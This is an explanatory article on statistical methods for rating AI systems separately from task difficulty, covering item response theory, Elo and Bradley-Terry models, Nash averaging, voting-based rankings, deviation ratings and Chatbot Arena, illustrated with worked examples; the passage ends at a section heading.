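# Separating agent skill from task difficulty when rating AI systems

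## Why averages mislead, and how ability and difficulty are estimated together

Evaluators usually test an AI system on a benchmark, a collection of tasks such as exam questions, programming problems or games, and publish the share of tasks it passed. This share depends on both the system's ability and the tasks' difficulty. Several statistical methods distinguish the two and put them on one scale, which lets evaluators compare systems that took different tests. Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where examiners had to compare pupils who sat different papers. Elo ratings come from chess, where players meet different opponents. AI researchers have borrowed both, and ratings of this kind now underlie chatbot leaderboards, indices of general AI progress and a US government comparison of American and Chinese systems.

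The mathematics is much older than AI benchmarks. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone showed how to place opinions and preferences on a numerical scale by asking people to compare them in pairs. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their formula for ranking competitors from paired comparisons in 1952, and Arpad Elo built a chess rating system on the same idea. Frederic Lord was working on the theory of test scores in the early 1950s, the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published his model of test-taking in 1960, and Allan Birnbaum developed much of the theory of estimation in 1968. Truong and Koyejo (2025) note in *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook on testing AI, that Rasch's formula had already appeared elsewhere. They credit him with the requirement behind it, that a comparison between two people should not depend on which questions they were given.

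For dangerous capabilities, which could enable severe harm such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, the trend often matters more than any single score. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published safety frameworks that name levels of capability at which they would strengthen their safeguards. To have those safeguards ready in time, a developer has to know how fast its systems are approaching the next level. Governments also need to know this to write rules or judge how far another country's developers lag behind. The companies' levels are not currently comparable. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter in the 2026 edition of the same textbook, suggests that IRT could put them on a common scale, but only if researchers who measure how much AI helps people with dangerous work released their results task by task. No researchers do this for chemical, biological, radiological or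 nuclear weapons.

### Three systems and two sets of tasks

Suppose an evaluator has a set of easy tasks and a set of hard ones. System A takes only the hard set, system B takes only the easy set, and system C takes both.

| System | Easy tasks (difficulty −2) | Hard tasks (difficulty +2) | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | not tested | 27% | 27% |
| B | 88% | not tested | 88% |
| C | 92% | 18% | 55% |

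B has the highest raw average of the three systems and A the lowest, at 27%. But A attempted no easy tasks, and nobody can interpret its score without knowing how another system did on the same tasks.

C's results supply that information. To use them, we convert each pass rate into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A pass rate of 50% is 0 in log-odds, 73% is 1, 88% is 2 and 95% is 3. Rates below 50% mirror these with a negative sign, so 27% is −1. C's 92% on the easy set becomes 2.4, and its 18% on the hard set becomes −1.5. The same system took both sets, so the drop of about 4 must come from the tasks. On the hard set, A scores −1.0 and C scores −1.5, so A is about 0.5 above C. On the easy set, B scores 2.0 and C scores 2.4, so B is about 0.5 below C. A is therefore about 1 ahead of B, although they had no task in common, and the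 order of the three systems is the reverse of the one given by the raw averages.

Percentage points would have understated skill gaps on the easy tasks, because a given difference in skill turns few failures into passes when both agents are already close to 100%. A beats C by 9 points on the hard tasks and C beats B by only 4 on the easy ones, where B and C are both near that ceiling, but the two gaps are nearly equal in log-odds.

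The same numbers give predictions for the empty cells. A should pass about 95% of the easy tasks, and B about 12% of the hard ones. If all three systems had taken every task, the averages would have been 61% for A, 55% for C and 50% for B, which is the right order. Averages therefore mislead mainly when systems take different tasks and their averages are read as a measure of skill.

Real tables of results can look like the one above. The LiveCodeBench benchmark draws its problems from programming contests and keeps adding new ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's table of its results covers 72 systems and 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of it is filled, because older systems faced 713 or 880 problems and newer ones faced all of them. The problem is worse across benchmarks. In *Position*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for testing AI the way examiners test people. They imagine a medical system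 that scores 20% on one medical benchmark and 99% on another, and ask which result to trust.

Average scores can hide progress over time in two ways. If benchmark makers add harder tasks as fast as systems improve, the average stays flat while ability climbs. If they keep the same tasks, the benchmark saturates: top systems all score too high for their scores to distinguish them. A system whose ability rises from 1 to 2 in log-odds units goes from 95% to 98% on tasks of difficulty −2, but from 38% to 62% on tasks of difficulty 1.5. Someone who plotted only the easy tasks would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

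### The formulas

Rasch's model, also known as the 1PL model because it has one parameter per task, turns the arithmetic of the example into a general rule. Write θ for a system's ability and b for a task's difficulty. Then

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

or, in log-odds, simply θ − b. When ability equals difficulty the chance is 50%, which is how the model defines difficulty. Two systems with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ that face the same task differ in log-odds by (θ₁ − b) − (θ₂ − b) = θ₁ − θ₂. The difficulty drops out. This is why C could serve as a yardstick on either set, and it is what Rasch meant by comparisons that do not depend on the questions.

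The 1PL model also shows when a raw average is good enough. If every system takes the same tasks and the model holds, the number of tasks a system passes is a sufficient statistic for its ability, meaning that knowing which tasks it passed adds no further information about ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* argues that anyone who reports only an average has implicitly assumed the 1PL model and ought to check whether it fits. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, similarly object that averaging treats all questions as equally informative. Both points apply when an average is used to measure ability, but not when someone only wants to know what share of these particular tasks a system can do.

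Often tasks do differ in how informative they are. The 2PL model gives each task a second parameter, its discrimination or slope a:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

A system one unit above a task's difficulty passes 88% of the time if the slope is 2, and 62% of the time if it is 0.5. A task with a steep slope separates able systems from less able ones more sharply, so its result deserves more weight, and a plain count of passes loses information when slopes differ. Slopes can also expose broken tasks. Zhuang and colleagues cite a reading-comprehension question with a negative estimated slope, meaning that better systems were more likely to fail it, because the answer key was faulty. For multiple-choice tests, a three-parameter version adds a minimum pass rate to account for lucky guesses, about 25% when a question has four options.

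Psychometricians have argued for decades over whether the model should include a separate slope for each task. Followers of Rasch hold that tasks with different slopes do not measure quite the same thing, and they would discard tasks that do not fit. Their opponents reply that no real data fit perfectly and that discarding tasks discards evidence. The choice affects how differences in ability are interpreted. Under the 1PL model, a given gap in ability means the same gap in log-odds on every task. Under the 2PL model, the gap in log-odds is a(θ₁ − θ₂), so it grows with the task's slope. Truong and Koyejo use the simpler model when it fits adequately and the richer one otherwise.

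Bradley and Terry's model covers contests between two competitors:

chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − θj))

This is the 1PL formula with an opponent's strength in place of the difficulty. We can also treat each task as an opponent that wins when the system fails and loses when the system passes. The task's difficulty is then its playing strength, and a benchmark is a tournament in which systems play only against tasks. This equivalence explains why methods from chess and school examinations often appear together in AI evaluation.

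Elo's system is a Bradley-Terry model in different units. With ratings R,

chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Since one unit of log-odds multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, it corresponds to 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. A's lead over B in the example is therefore worth about 174 points, and a chess player with that lead should score 73% against the weaker player. Classical Elo updates ratings after every game:

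new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets how quickly ratings move. With K at 20, a favourite with an expected score of 0.73 gains about 5 points by winning and loses about 15 by losing. Updating after each game suits a chess federation because its players improve and decline. An evaluator with all the results and unchanging systems can do better by fitting every rating at once.

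### Fitting abilities and difficulties together

In the three-system example, the task difficulties were given. In practice they are unknown, and the evaluator must infer both abilities and difficulties from the same results. These results form a table with a row for each system and a column for each task. Each entry is 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure, or blank if the system was not tested on that task. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the abilities and difficulties that make the observed entries most probable.

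For any guess at the parameters, the 1PL formula gives every filled cell a probability: the chance of passing if the system passed, and one minus that chance if it failed. The product of these over all filled cells is the likelihood. Computers work with its logarithm, which is a sum:

log-likelihood = sum over filled cells of [ y(θ − b) − log(1 + e^(θ − b)) ]

Here y is the 1 or 0 in the cell. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Learning* shows that the sum's rate of change with respect to one system's ability is the number of tasks that system passed minus the number predicted. The computer raises a system's ability if it passed more tasks than predicted, and lowers a task's difficulty if more systems passed it than predicted. It then predicts again and repeats these steps until the predicted and observed numbers of passes agree.

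In the example, suppose each set has 100 tasks and, for simplicity, a single difficulty. Every ability and difficulty starts at zero, so every predicted pass rate is 50%. B passed 88 tasks against a prediction of 50, so its ability estimate rises, while A passed only 27, so its estimate falls. So far, the procedure repeats the raw average's mistake of rating B above A. But it also adjusts the difficulties. Systems passed the easy set 180 times in 200 attempts and the hard set only 45 times in 200, so the easy set's estimated difficulty falls and the hard set's rises. C's single ability has to fit both its 92 easy passes and its 18 hard ones, which requires a gap of about 4 between the two difficulties. With that gap, A's 27 hard passes indicate more ability than B's 88 easy ones. The ability estimates settle near 1 for A, 0.5 for C and 0 for B.

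The final predictions match all four pass rates exactly. This is expected, because once the zero of the scale is fixed, the model has four free parameters to fit four rates. A real table has far more cells than parameters, so a poor match there is evidence against the model.

The sum leaves out empty cells, so the evaluator does not have to guess what A would have scored on the easy tasks or give it a zero. *Estimation methods*, in the manual for the Rasch-fitting program Winsteps, says that missing results make the estimates less precise but do not bias them, provided that the data fit the model. LiveCodeBench's gaps follow from release dates, which is harmless if the difficulties are right. But if a developer publishes only the scores on which its system did unusually well, whether a score is missing depends on the score itself, and the 1PL formula cannot correct for that.

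Fitting everything jointly also biases the difficulty estimates. Each new system adds an ability that must be estimated from that system's results alone, so errors in the abilities carry over into the difficulties no matter how many systems are added. Stanford AIMS Lab considers this bias small once a benchmark has more than about 100 tasks. For shorter tests, statisticians can condition on each system's total score, which removes the abilities from the calculation but works only for the 1PL model, or they can assume that abilities follow a bell curve and average over it.

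### Linking

Without C in the example, we couldn't tell from the results how A compares with B. Adding 5 to A's ability and 5 to the difficulty of every hard task would leave each predicted pass rate unchanged, so the results would fit equally well whether A was far ahead of B or far behind. Putting two groups of results on one scale, which testers call linking, therefore requires some overlap between them. Zhuang and colleagues name two usual forms of overlap, which are tasks that appear on both tests and test-takers who took both.

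The comparison between A and B can be no more precise than the link through C. With 100 tasks in each set, A's estimated lead over B is about 1, with a standard error of about 0.6, so the evidence that A is better is weak. More than half of the variance comes from C's results. If A and B had both taken the hard set, C would not have been needed and the standard error would have been about 0.4.

Training on test tasks can also distort the estimates. If C's training data contained some of the easy tasks, C might pass 97% of the easy set instead of 92%. The two sets would then seem to be 5 units apart instead of 4, and A's estimated lead over B would double to 2 units, although neither system had changed. Long-run trends are especially vulnerable to such errors. Old and new systems rarely take the same tests, so they have to be compared through a chain of intermediate systems and benchmarks,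 and each link adds error.

### Tasks that everyone passes or fails

Overlap helps little if the shared tasks are much too easy or too hard for the systems being compared. Fisher information measures how much a single result narrows down an estimate. In the 1PL model it equals P(1 − P), where P is the chance of passing. It peaks at 0.25 when the chance is 50%, and falls to about 0.05 at 95% and 0.01 at 99%. About 25 tasks that a system passes 99% of the time therefore provide as much information as one task that it passes half the time.

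If every system passes a task, lowering the task's estimated difficulty always improves the fit slightly, so no finite estimate is best. Likewise, no finite ability estimate is best for a system that passes or fails every task. A lecture handout from WU Vienna tells students to remove such tasks and test-takers before fitting, while Winsteps leaves these extreme scores out of the main calculation and estimates them separately. The alternative is to add a prior, a starting assumption that most values lie near the middle of the scale, which keeps the estimates finite.

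A prior makes an estimate possible, but the estimate then depends a good deal on the prior. This matters for dangerous capabilities, where evaluators often care most about systems at one end of the scale. If no system can yet complete any of a set of difficult cyberattacks, the results put an upper limit on ability but cannot show how close the best system is to its first success. Once a system completes all of them, the results give only a lower limit on its ability.

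### Choosing a zero and a unit

Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the differences θ − b, and therefore all the predictions, unchanged. The results don't determine where zero lies, so the evaluator has to choose. Common choices are to make the abilities or the difficulties average zero, to fix one system or task as a reference, or to use a prior centred on zero. The choice affects how ratings change over time. If zero is the average system, each batch of stronger systems moves it, and an old system's rating falls even though the system hasn't changed, which a fixed reference point avoids.

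The choice of unit is also arbitrary. The 1PL formula above uses log-odds, but Elo's formula makes the same predictions with numbers 174 times as large. The 2PL formula leaves the unit open, because multiplying all abilities and difficulties by 10 and dividing all slopes by 10 changes none of its predictions.

The zero on an ability scale is a convention, as it is in Celsius, where 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. If B is at 0, C at 0.5 and A at 1, A looks twice as able as C. On an Elo scale with B at 1500, C is at 1587 and A at 1674, so A no longer looks twice as able. But on both scales, A's lead over B is twice C's lead over B. Whether a rate of growth on such a scale means anything is harder to say, and depends on more than the choice of zero and unit.

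### What has to hold

All of this assumes that one number can describe a system. If one system is better at mathematics and another at programming, their ranking depends on the mix of tasks, and no single ability score can reproduce both results. In head-to-head contests, the same problem can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A good fit does not prove that one number is enough. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* shows that two separate but related abilities can produce exactly the same correlations between tasks as one general ability plus some specific skills. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the results alone which explanation is right.

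The likelihood also multiplies the cell probabilities together, which assumes that results are independent given ability and difficulty. Questions about the same passage, or programming tasks that share a template, violate this assumption. For example, a system that misreads a passage will tend to fail all the questions about it. One hundred such tasks may provide little more information than twenty unrelated ones, and the calculated error bars will then be too narrow.

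Each task's difficulty also has to stay constant. A task becomes easier for any system whose training data included its solution, and the formulas then overestimate that system's ability. Rewording a task can change its difficulty too. Jo and Wilson tested seven open language models on eight sets of tasks and compared their scores on the original and reworded questions. In 38 of 56 cases the scores differed systematically, by up to 15 percentage points. The original wording was easier for some systems and harder for others, which a single difficulty value per task cannot represent. Developers also study benchmarks and train for them, which complicates measurement over time. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) describe this as measuring a capability that may change in response to the measurement itself.

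An evaluator can run the same AI system on the same task a hundred times and measure its chance of passing directly. A school examiner sees only one pass or failure, because a pupil who has seen a question cannot attempt it fresh again. With enough runs, an AI evaluator can check whether the log-odds gap between two systems is the same from task to task, as the 1PL model requires. Ordinary results allow weaker checks. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a study of nine benchmarks that looked for questions whose results conflicted with the rest of the test. When human experts inspected the 50 most suspicious questions on a benchmark, they found as many as 42 defective, with wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording or faulty grading.

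## Game-playing agents rated against their environments

Reinforcement learning researchers train AI systems, called agents, by trial and error on tasks, called environments, with a score as the reward. One of their best-known test suites, the Arcade Learning Environment, contains more than fifty Atari 2600 games, such as Pong. Researchers usually compare agents by their average score over all the games. But a good score may be 20 points in one game and 20,000 in another, so they first rescale the scores, for example by setting the worst agent's result on each game to 0 and the best agent's to 1. The average then depends on which games are in the suite and which agents did worst and best on each game.

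### A game as an opponent

An evaluator who wants Elo ratings can treat each game as an opponent. This requires a definition of winning, such as reaching a human player's score. The game's rating then belongs to the game and the target together, and a higher target makes a stronger opponent. After each attempt, the agent's rating changes by the usual Elo update, with the environment's rating E in place of an opponent's. The environment's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction:

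new environment rating = E − K × (actual result − expected result)

Suppose an agent rated 1500 passes an environment rated 1700. Its expected result was 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24. With K at 32, it gains 32 × 0.76, about 24 points, and rises to 1524, while the environment falls to 1676. If the agent had failed, it would have lost only about 8 points. The gains and losses balance when the agent passes 24% of the time, as the 200-point gap predicts.

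Ratings updated this way depend on the order of play. Suppose an agent plays the same game twenty times, passing ten times and failing ten times. If the passes all come first, the agent finishes at 1518, 164 points below the game's 1682. If the failures all come first, it finishes at 1644, 88 points above the game's 1556. Each update starts from the latest ratings, so recent results count for more than old ones. This suits an agent that is still learning, but not one whose skill is fixed. A joint fit uses only the totals, so it would give the agent and the game equal ratings in both cases, since the agent passed half the time.

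### Agents that are good at different games

The 2PL model describes each game by its difficulty and slope, but each agent only by its ability. In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) added a second measure for agents, generality. They studied all four indicators on the Atari games and on the games of the General Video Game AI competition, in which programs have to play many different arcade-style games.

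Just as a highly discriminating game separates agents sharply by ability, an agent with high generality separates games sharply by difficulty, passing nearly all the easy ones and failing nearly all the hard ones. If ten games are ordered from easiest to hardest, one agent might pass the first five while another passes the first, third, fifth, eighth and tenth. The 1PL model gives both agents the same ability because it uses only the number of passes, but the first agent has much higher generality. An evaluator who relied on ability alone would expect the second agent to fail the eighth and tenth games, and this mistake matters if one of the hard tasks is dangerous.

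Newer results on the same family of video games show how uneven agents can be. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) translated the games into text so that language models could play them. It ran nine models five times on each of five levels in six games, and compared them with older programs, some of which choose moves by searching ahead. The table shows win rates for two of the language models and two of the search programs, including olets, which had won an international competition on these games.

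| Agent | Type | Aliens | Escape | Zelda | Sokoban | Boulderdash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | language model | 80% | 96% | 76% | 68% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-r3.2 | language model | 28% | 60% | 64% | 56% | 0% |
| olets | search | 100% | 68% | 76% | 24% | 56% |
| sampleMCTS | search | 100% | 0% | 24% | 40% | 28% |

Sokoban is much easier than Boulderdash for Gemini-3-flash but harder than Boulderdash for olets. Under the 1PL model, the log-odds gap between two agents should be the same on every game. Gemini-3-flash leads olets by 2.4 on Escape and 1.9 on Sokoban, the two are level on Zelda, and olets leads on Boulderdash and the remaining game. With so few runs, noise could explain some of the variation among Escape, Sokoban and Zelda, but not the result on Boulderdash.

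None of the nine language models won a single level of Boulderdash, but another kind of program wins more than half the time. An evaluator who had tested only the language models would have had no sign of this, and would have put the game's difficulty above anything their results could measure. Difficulty estimated from results applies only to the agents that were tested, so a new kind of agent can change the order of difficulty in any suite. All nine models are now well behind the best, so their win rates are weak evidence of what language models can do today.

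### Copied tasks, copied agents and cycles

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes agent-versus-task evaluation, in which agents attempt a set of environments, from agent-versus-agent evaluation, in which they play one another, as in Go. Averages and Elo ratings are flawed in both settings because they change when someone adds a redundant task or agent.

Their example for tasks has three agents with the following scores.

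| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Near-copy of task 3 | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 84 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 88 |

Adding a near-copy of task 3 reverses the ranking. Whoever assembles a suite can therefore favour an agent, on purpose or by accident, by including several versions of a task it does well. Fitting ability and difficulty together does not prevent this, because the rating model still treats task 3 and its near-copy as independent evidence about each agent.

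When agents are rated by playing each other, adding a copy of one agent can distort the ratings of the others. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and C beats A 90% of the time. All three have the same Elo rating. If a second copy of C enters, A usually loses to both copies and its rating drops by more than 60 points, while B usually beats both and gains as much. B is now rated over 100 points above A, although A still beats B 90% of the time. Duplicates matter less when agents are tested against tasks. If every agent attempts every task, a duplicate agent doesn't change how many tasks the others pass, so their ranking under the 1PL model stays the same.

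Adding copies of an agent can make Elo's predictions less accurate even when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which agent A beats B 55% of the time and C 90% of the time, while B beats C 52% of the time. With one copy of each agent, fitting all the ratings jointly predicts that A beats C about 78% of the time, already below the actual 90%. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to about 63%, because the many close games against B now dominate the fit.

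Cycles also occur among real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues found one in published results for seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and a rival program, Zen. One version of AlphaGo relied on its value network, which judges positions, and another relied on its policy network, which proposes moves. The value version beat the policy version 70% of the time, the policy version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to all eight programs gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

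There is a simple test for whether Elo ratings can reproduce a set of results exactly. For any three agents, add up the log-odds of A beating B, of B beating C and of C beating A. Each is a difference between two ratings, so the sum must be zero. In the 90% cycle above, each term is 2.2 and the sum is 6.6. To capture such patterns, Balduzzi and colleagues gave each agent two further numbers, u and v, beside its rating r:

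log-odds that i beats j = ri − rj + ui·vj − vi·uj

The last two terms can make A the favourite over B, B over C and C over A at the same time, which differences between single ratings cannot do. With these terms, the formula gave the right favourite in all three Go pairings. But the agent with the higher r is no longer always the favourite, so the rating loses what made it attractive.

### Nash averaging

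Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a rating that copies could not affect. Their method, Nash averaging, derives the weight of each agent or task from a game between two imaginary players. Each player chooses an agent, or a mix of agents with fixed probabilities, and scores the log-odds that this choice beats the other player's. If one agent has better than even odds against all the rest, both players choose it. In the 90% cycle, both choose one third of each agent, the only mix that no other mix can beat. Game theorists call such a pair of choices a Nash equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. An agent's rating is its average result against the equilibrium mix.

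If C enters twice, A and B keep their weights of one third and each copy of C gets one sixth. All the ratings stay at zero.

For a suite of tasks, one side of the game picks agents that score high and the other picks environments where those agents score low. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari games. The human ranked eighth by plain average, with 0.47 against 0.76 for the best agent, but tied for first with four AI agents under Nash averaging. They concluded that AI had not yet surpassed people on Atari, and had appeared to because the suite contained too many games that suited the agents of the time.

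That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The method guarantees the tie, because all agents with positive weight in an equilibrium must have equal ratings. The data did show that the human belonged to this group, but that result rested on five of the 54 games: Double Dunk, Centipede, Private Eye, Asterix and Montezuma's Revenge. The other 49 had zero weight.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledged several limits. The weights depend on which agents are in the data, and the evaluator can't overrule them, even with a good reason to care about a particular task. The weights can also jump after a tiny change in the results, as in one of their three-agent examples, where an agent's weight goes from one half to one. These jumps make the rating poorly suited to measuring trends.

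### Games as voters

Lanctot and colleagues (2023) also object that Nash averaging needs scores that are comparable across tasks, discards most of the tasks, and can give very different results when agents enter or leave. They propose treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst, and combining the rankings with a voting rule. Scores from different games, such as Pong and Asterix, then don't have to be converted to a common scale.

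The running example ranks three agents, A, B and C, in five events. Two events rank them C, A, B. The other three rank them A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, C, A. C finishes ahead of A in three of the five events and ahead of B in three. Voting theorists call an option that wins every head-to-head comparison a Condorcet winner. Elo gives A and C the same rating, because each wins six of its ten comparisons and the rating depends only on that total.

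Proofs about voting rules show that some reasonable requirements conflict. An evaluator might want the Condorcet winner to come first whenever there is one, and might also want an agent that wins on each of two separate sets of tasks to win on the combined set. No rule that always names a definite winner can guarantee both properties. A method called maximal lotteries can, because it returns probabilities instead. Adding copies of an agent also doesn't distort the method's results. Maximal lotteries is closely related to Nash averaging, but it counts the tasks on which one agent beats another and ignores how large each win is.

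Copying a task, by contrast, gives that game a second vote. Lanctot and colleagues accept this deliberately, because a method that ignores copies of tasks leaves the evaluator no way to give an important task more weight.

Voting's main drawback as a measure of progress is that it discards margins of victory. An agent that narrowly beats its predecessor on every game gets the same result as one that beats it by a wide margin. Voting can therefore show which of two systems is ahead, but not whether progress is speeding up.

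Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, partly returned to numerical ratings. Their method looks for ratings whose order contradicts as few of the observed comparisons as possible, by minimising a smooth approximation of that number step by step. Elo's penalty for a surprising result keeps growing with the gap in ratings, whereas the new method's penalty levels off, so a few freak results cannot move a rating far. They proved that the method puts a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists, which Elo may fail to do. In simulated tournaments it recovered the true ranking better than competing methods when at least 59% of the comparisons were missing. It also came closest to the best possible ranking on held-out games from a set of 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. But the ratings only put agents in order, and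 the distances between them don't measure how much better one agent is than another.

### Deviation ratings and the hardest solvable games

Nash averaging chooses games adversarially, so it can give weight to games that are hard for every agent and do little to show which agent is better. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a three-player version of the imaginary game. Two players each choose an agent, and each player's reward is how far their agent outscores the other's on the chosen task. The third player chooses the task, and their reward is the size of that gap, whichever agent is ahead. This player gets no reward for a task that all agents fail or all complete perfectly, so the weight moves to tasks that some good agents can do and others can't.

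With three players, Nash equilibria are hard to compute and may not be unique. Marris and colleagues use a looser kind of equilibrium, in which a shared random device recommends a choice to each player and no player would do better on average by committing to one choice in advance. An agent's deviation rating is the average change in payoff to a player who ignores the recommendations and always picks that agent. The rating is never above zero, and the best agents have ratings closest to zero. Among all the equilibria, the method selects the one in which deviating lowers the player's payoff most. Copying an agent or task adds nothing new to the calculation, so the ratings stay the same.

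Marris and colleagues gathered published Atari results for 20 agents, including a human player and several systems much stronger than those of 2018. By plain average, the human came 18th, ahead only of DQN (DeepMind's early Atari agent) and an agent that pressed buttons at random. Under deviation ratings, the human rose to seventh. Three agents with different specialties tied for first. Agent57 did well on Pitfall, MuZero on Asteroids and Beam Rider, and a version of R2D2 on Solaris. Most of the older agents received very low ratings because they could not solve the games that deviation ratings weighted heavily.

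There is a good case for rating agents mainly on the hardest tasks that at least one of them can solve. Such a rating does not saturate as long as some task still separates the best agents. Adding easy tasks cannot inflate it, and evaluators don't have to prune their test suites by hand. It also reflects unusual strengths. If only one system can perform a difficult step of a cyberattack, that system deserves attention even if its average score is ordinary.

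The same feature makes the rating fragile. It can depend on a few tasks, so noise or a scoring error on one of them may change which system ranks first. Leaked solutions are a particular danger because if one system has trained on the answers to a task that its rivals cannot do, the resulting gap is the kind that increases the task's weight. The weights also depend on which agents are present, so a new system can change the ratings of all the old ones. Ratings from different years are therefore on different scales, and the difference between them is not a reliable measure of the rate of progress. Deviation ratings are more useful for identifying which current systems lead, and at what, than for measuring a trend.

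A single list of leaders may still hide differences between contexts, such as types of prompt or groups of users. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) compute a separate set of winners for each context in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*. They use people's preferences between agents, which can form cycles when added together even if each person is consistent. Since each person compares only a few agents, their method estimates the missing comparisons and includes a correction that keeps errors in those estimates from passing directly into the choice of winners.

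### How much the flaws matter in practice

Elo's failures in constructed examples do not show how often it fails on real data. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compares Elo with several alternatives when every test costs money. In each round, an algorithm chooses one task and two agents, sees a score for each agent, and reports a new ranking of all the agents. The algorithm's error combines the number of top agents it has failed to identify with the number of pairs it has put in the wrong order. This error is averaged over all rounds, which favors algorithms that find a good ranking early.

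Elo treats a task as a match between two agents, which the agent with the higher score wins. Because both agents face the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the comparison. But the task itself gets no rating, so the evaluator doesn't learn how hard it is.

Elo was consistently reliable, despite its known flaws. Soft Condorcet Optimization did about as well on artificial data and significantly better on real results from Atari agents. When the rankings on individual tasks differed strongly from the overall ranking, algorithms improved faster if they chose tasks to represent the different rankings in proportion.

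This result is reassuring for anyone who uses Elo to rank agents, but the artificial data favored Elo. The experimenters generated each task's ranking by randomly varying one true ranking, so there was always a single correct order to find. The comparison also scored only the order of the agents. An algorithm could score very well and still get the distances between agents wrong, and a trend in capability depends on those distances.

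### Difficulty without a population of agents

All the methods above infer a task's difficulty or weight from the results of the agents in the data. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) seeks a definition of difficulty that does not depend on which agents take the test. It considers all the possible policies for an environment, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. An environment is easy if many simple policies earn a high reward, and hard if only complex ones do. A policy's complexity is the length of the shortest program that can describe it. The paper applies this definition to agents in very small artificial worlds, which are rows of cells that change according to fixed rules. Nobody could list the policies for a large modern environment in the same way.

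Researchers who train terminal agents, which operate a computer by typing commands, have returned to the question because they need a steady supply of tasks that are hard but possible. Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, describe a solution as a series of steps. At each step the agent meets a situation and has to apply a skill. The difficulty of a step for a particular agent is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent reaches that situation and applies the right skill. They then replace the agent's probabilities with estimates of how common the situation is within the environment's family of related tasks, and how common the skill is in that situation. A research agent can make these estimates by searching the web. The result is the difficulty of the step for the environment family, and an agent's weakness is whatever difficulty remains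 after subtracting it:

weakness at a step = max(0, difficulty for this agent − difficulty for the environment family)

Suppose the reference estimates give a step a probability of one in ten, which corresponds to a difficulty of 2.3. For an agent that would manage it one time in a hundred, the difficulty is 4.6, so the agent's weakness is the difference, 2.3. An agent that would manage it one time in five does better than the reference, so its weakness is zero. The agent's weakness on the whole task is the sum of its weaknesses on the steps. Like item response theory, this method separates the agent from the task by subtracting one logarithmic quantity from another. But an ability rating balances strengths against failures, whereas here doing unusually well on one step cannot make up for doing unusually badly on another.

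Fan and colleagues used the family difficulty to make existing tasks harder. For up to 15 generations, they added steps or substituted rarer situations and skills, without looking at where particular models failed. They tested the harder tasks on three models from different developers (Hy4 preview, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). When each generation changed only one step, pass rates fluctuated but stayed above zero. When the changes were larger, pass rates fell steadily to zero for all three models. Training on the harder tasks raised the scores of two smaller models, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, by 14.4 and 18.0 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Training on tasks built around an agent's own failures raised scores less.

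If difficulty is a property of the task, harder tasks should be harder for every model, and the falling pass rates are consistent with that. They are weaker evidence that the difficulty estimates are accurate, since tasks can get harder for every model even when the estimates are wrong. How often a skill appears on the web mostly reflects what people do and write about, and Hernández-Orallo had already warned that many tasks that are very hard for people are very easy for machines, and vice versa.

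## Chatbot Arena and ratings from human votes

A cover letter or a holiday plan can't be scored automatically the way a video game can. Arena, a public website that Berkeley researchers launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, relies on its visitors' judgment instead. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous AI models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after that do not count.

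By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 models for its text leaderboard. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. Arena is now a company that sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put its revenue from these sales at $100 million a year.

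### From votes to ratings

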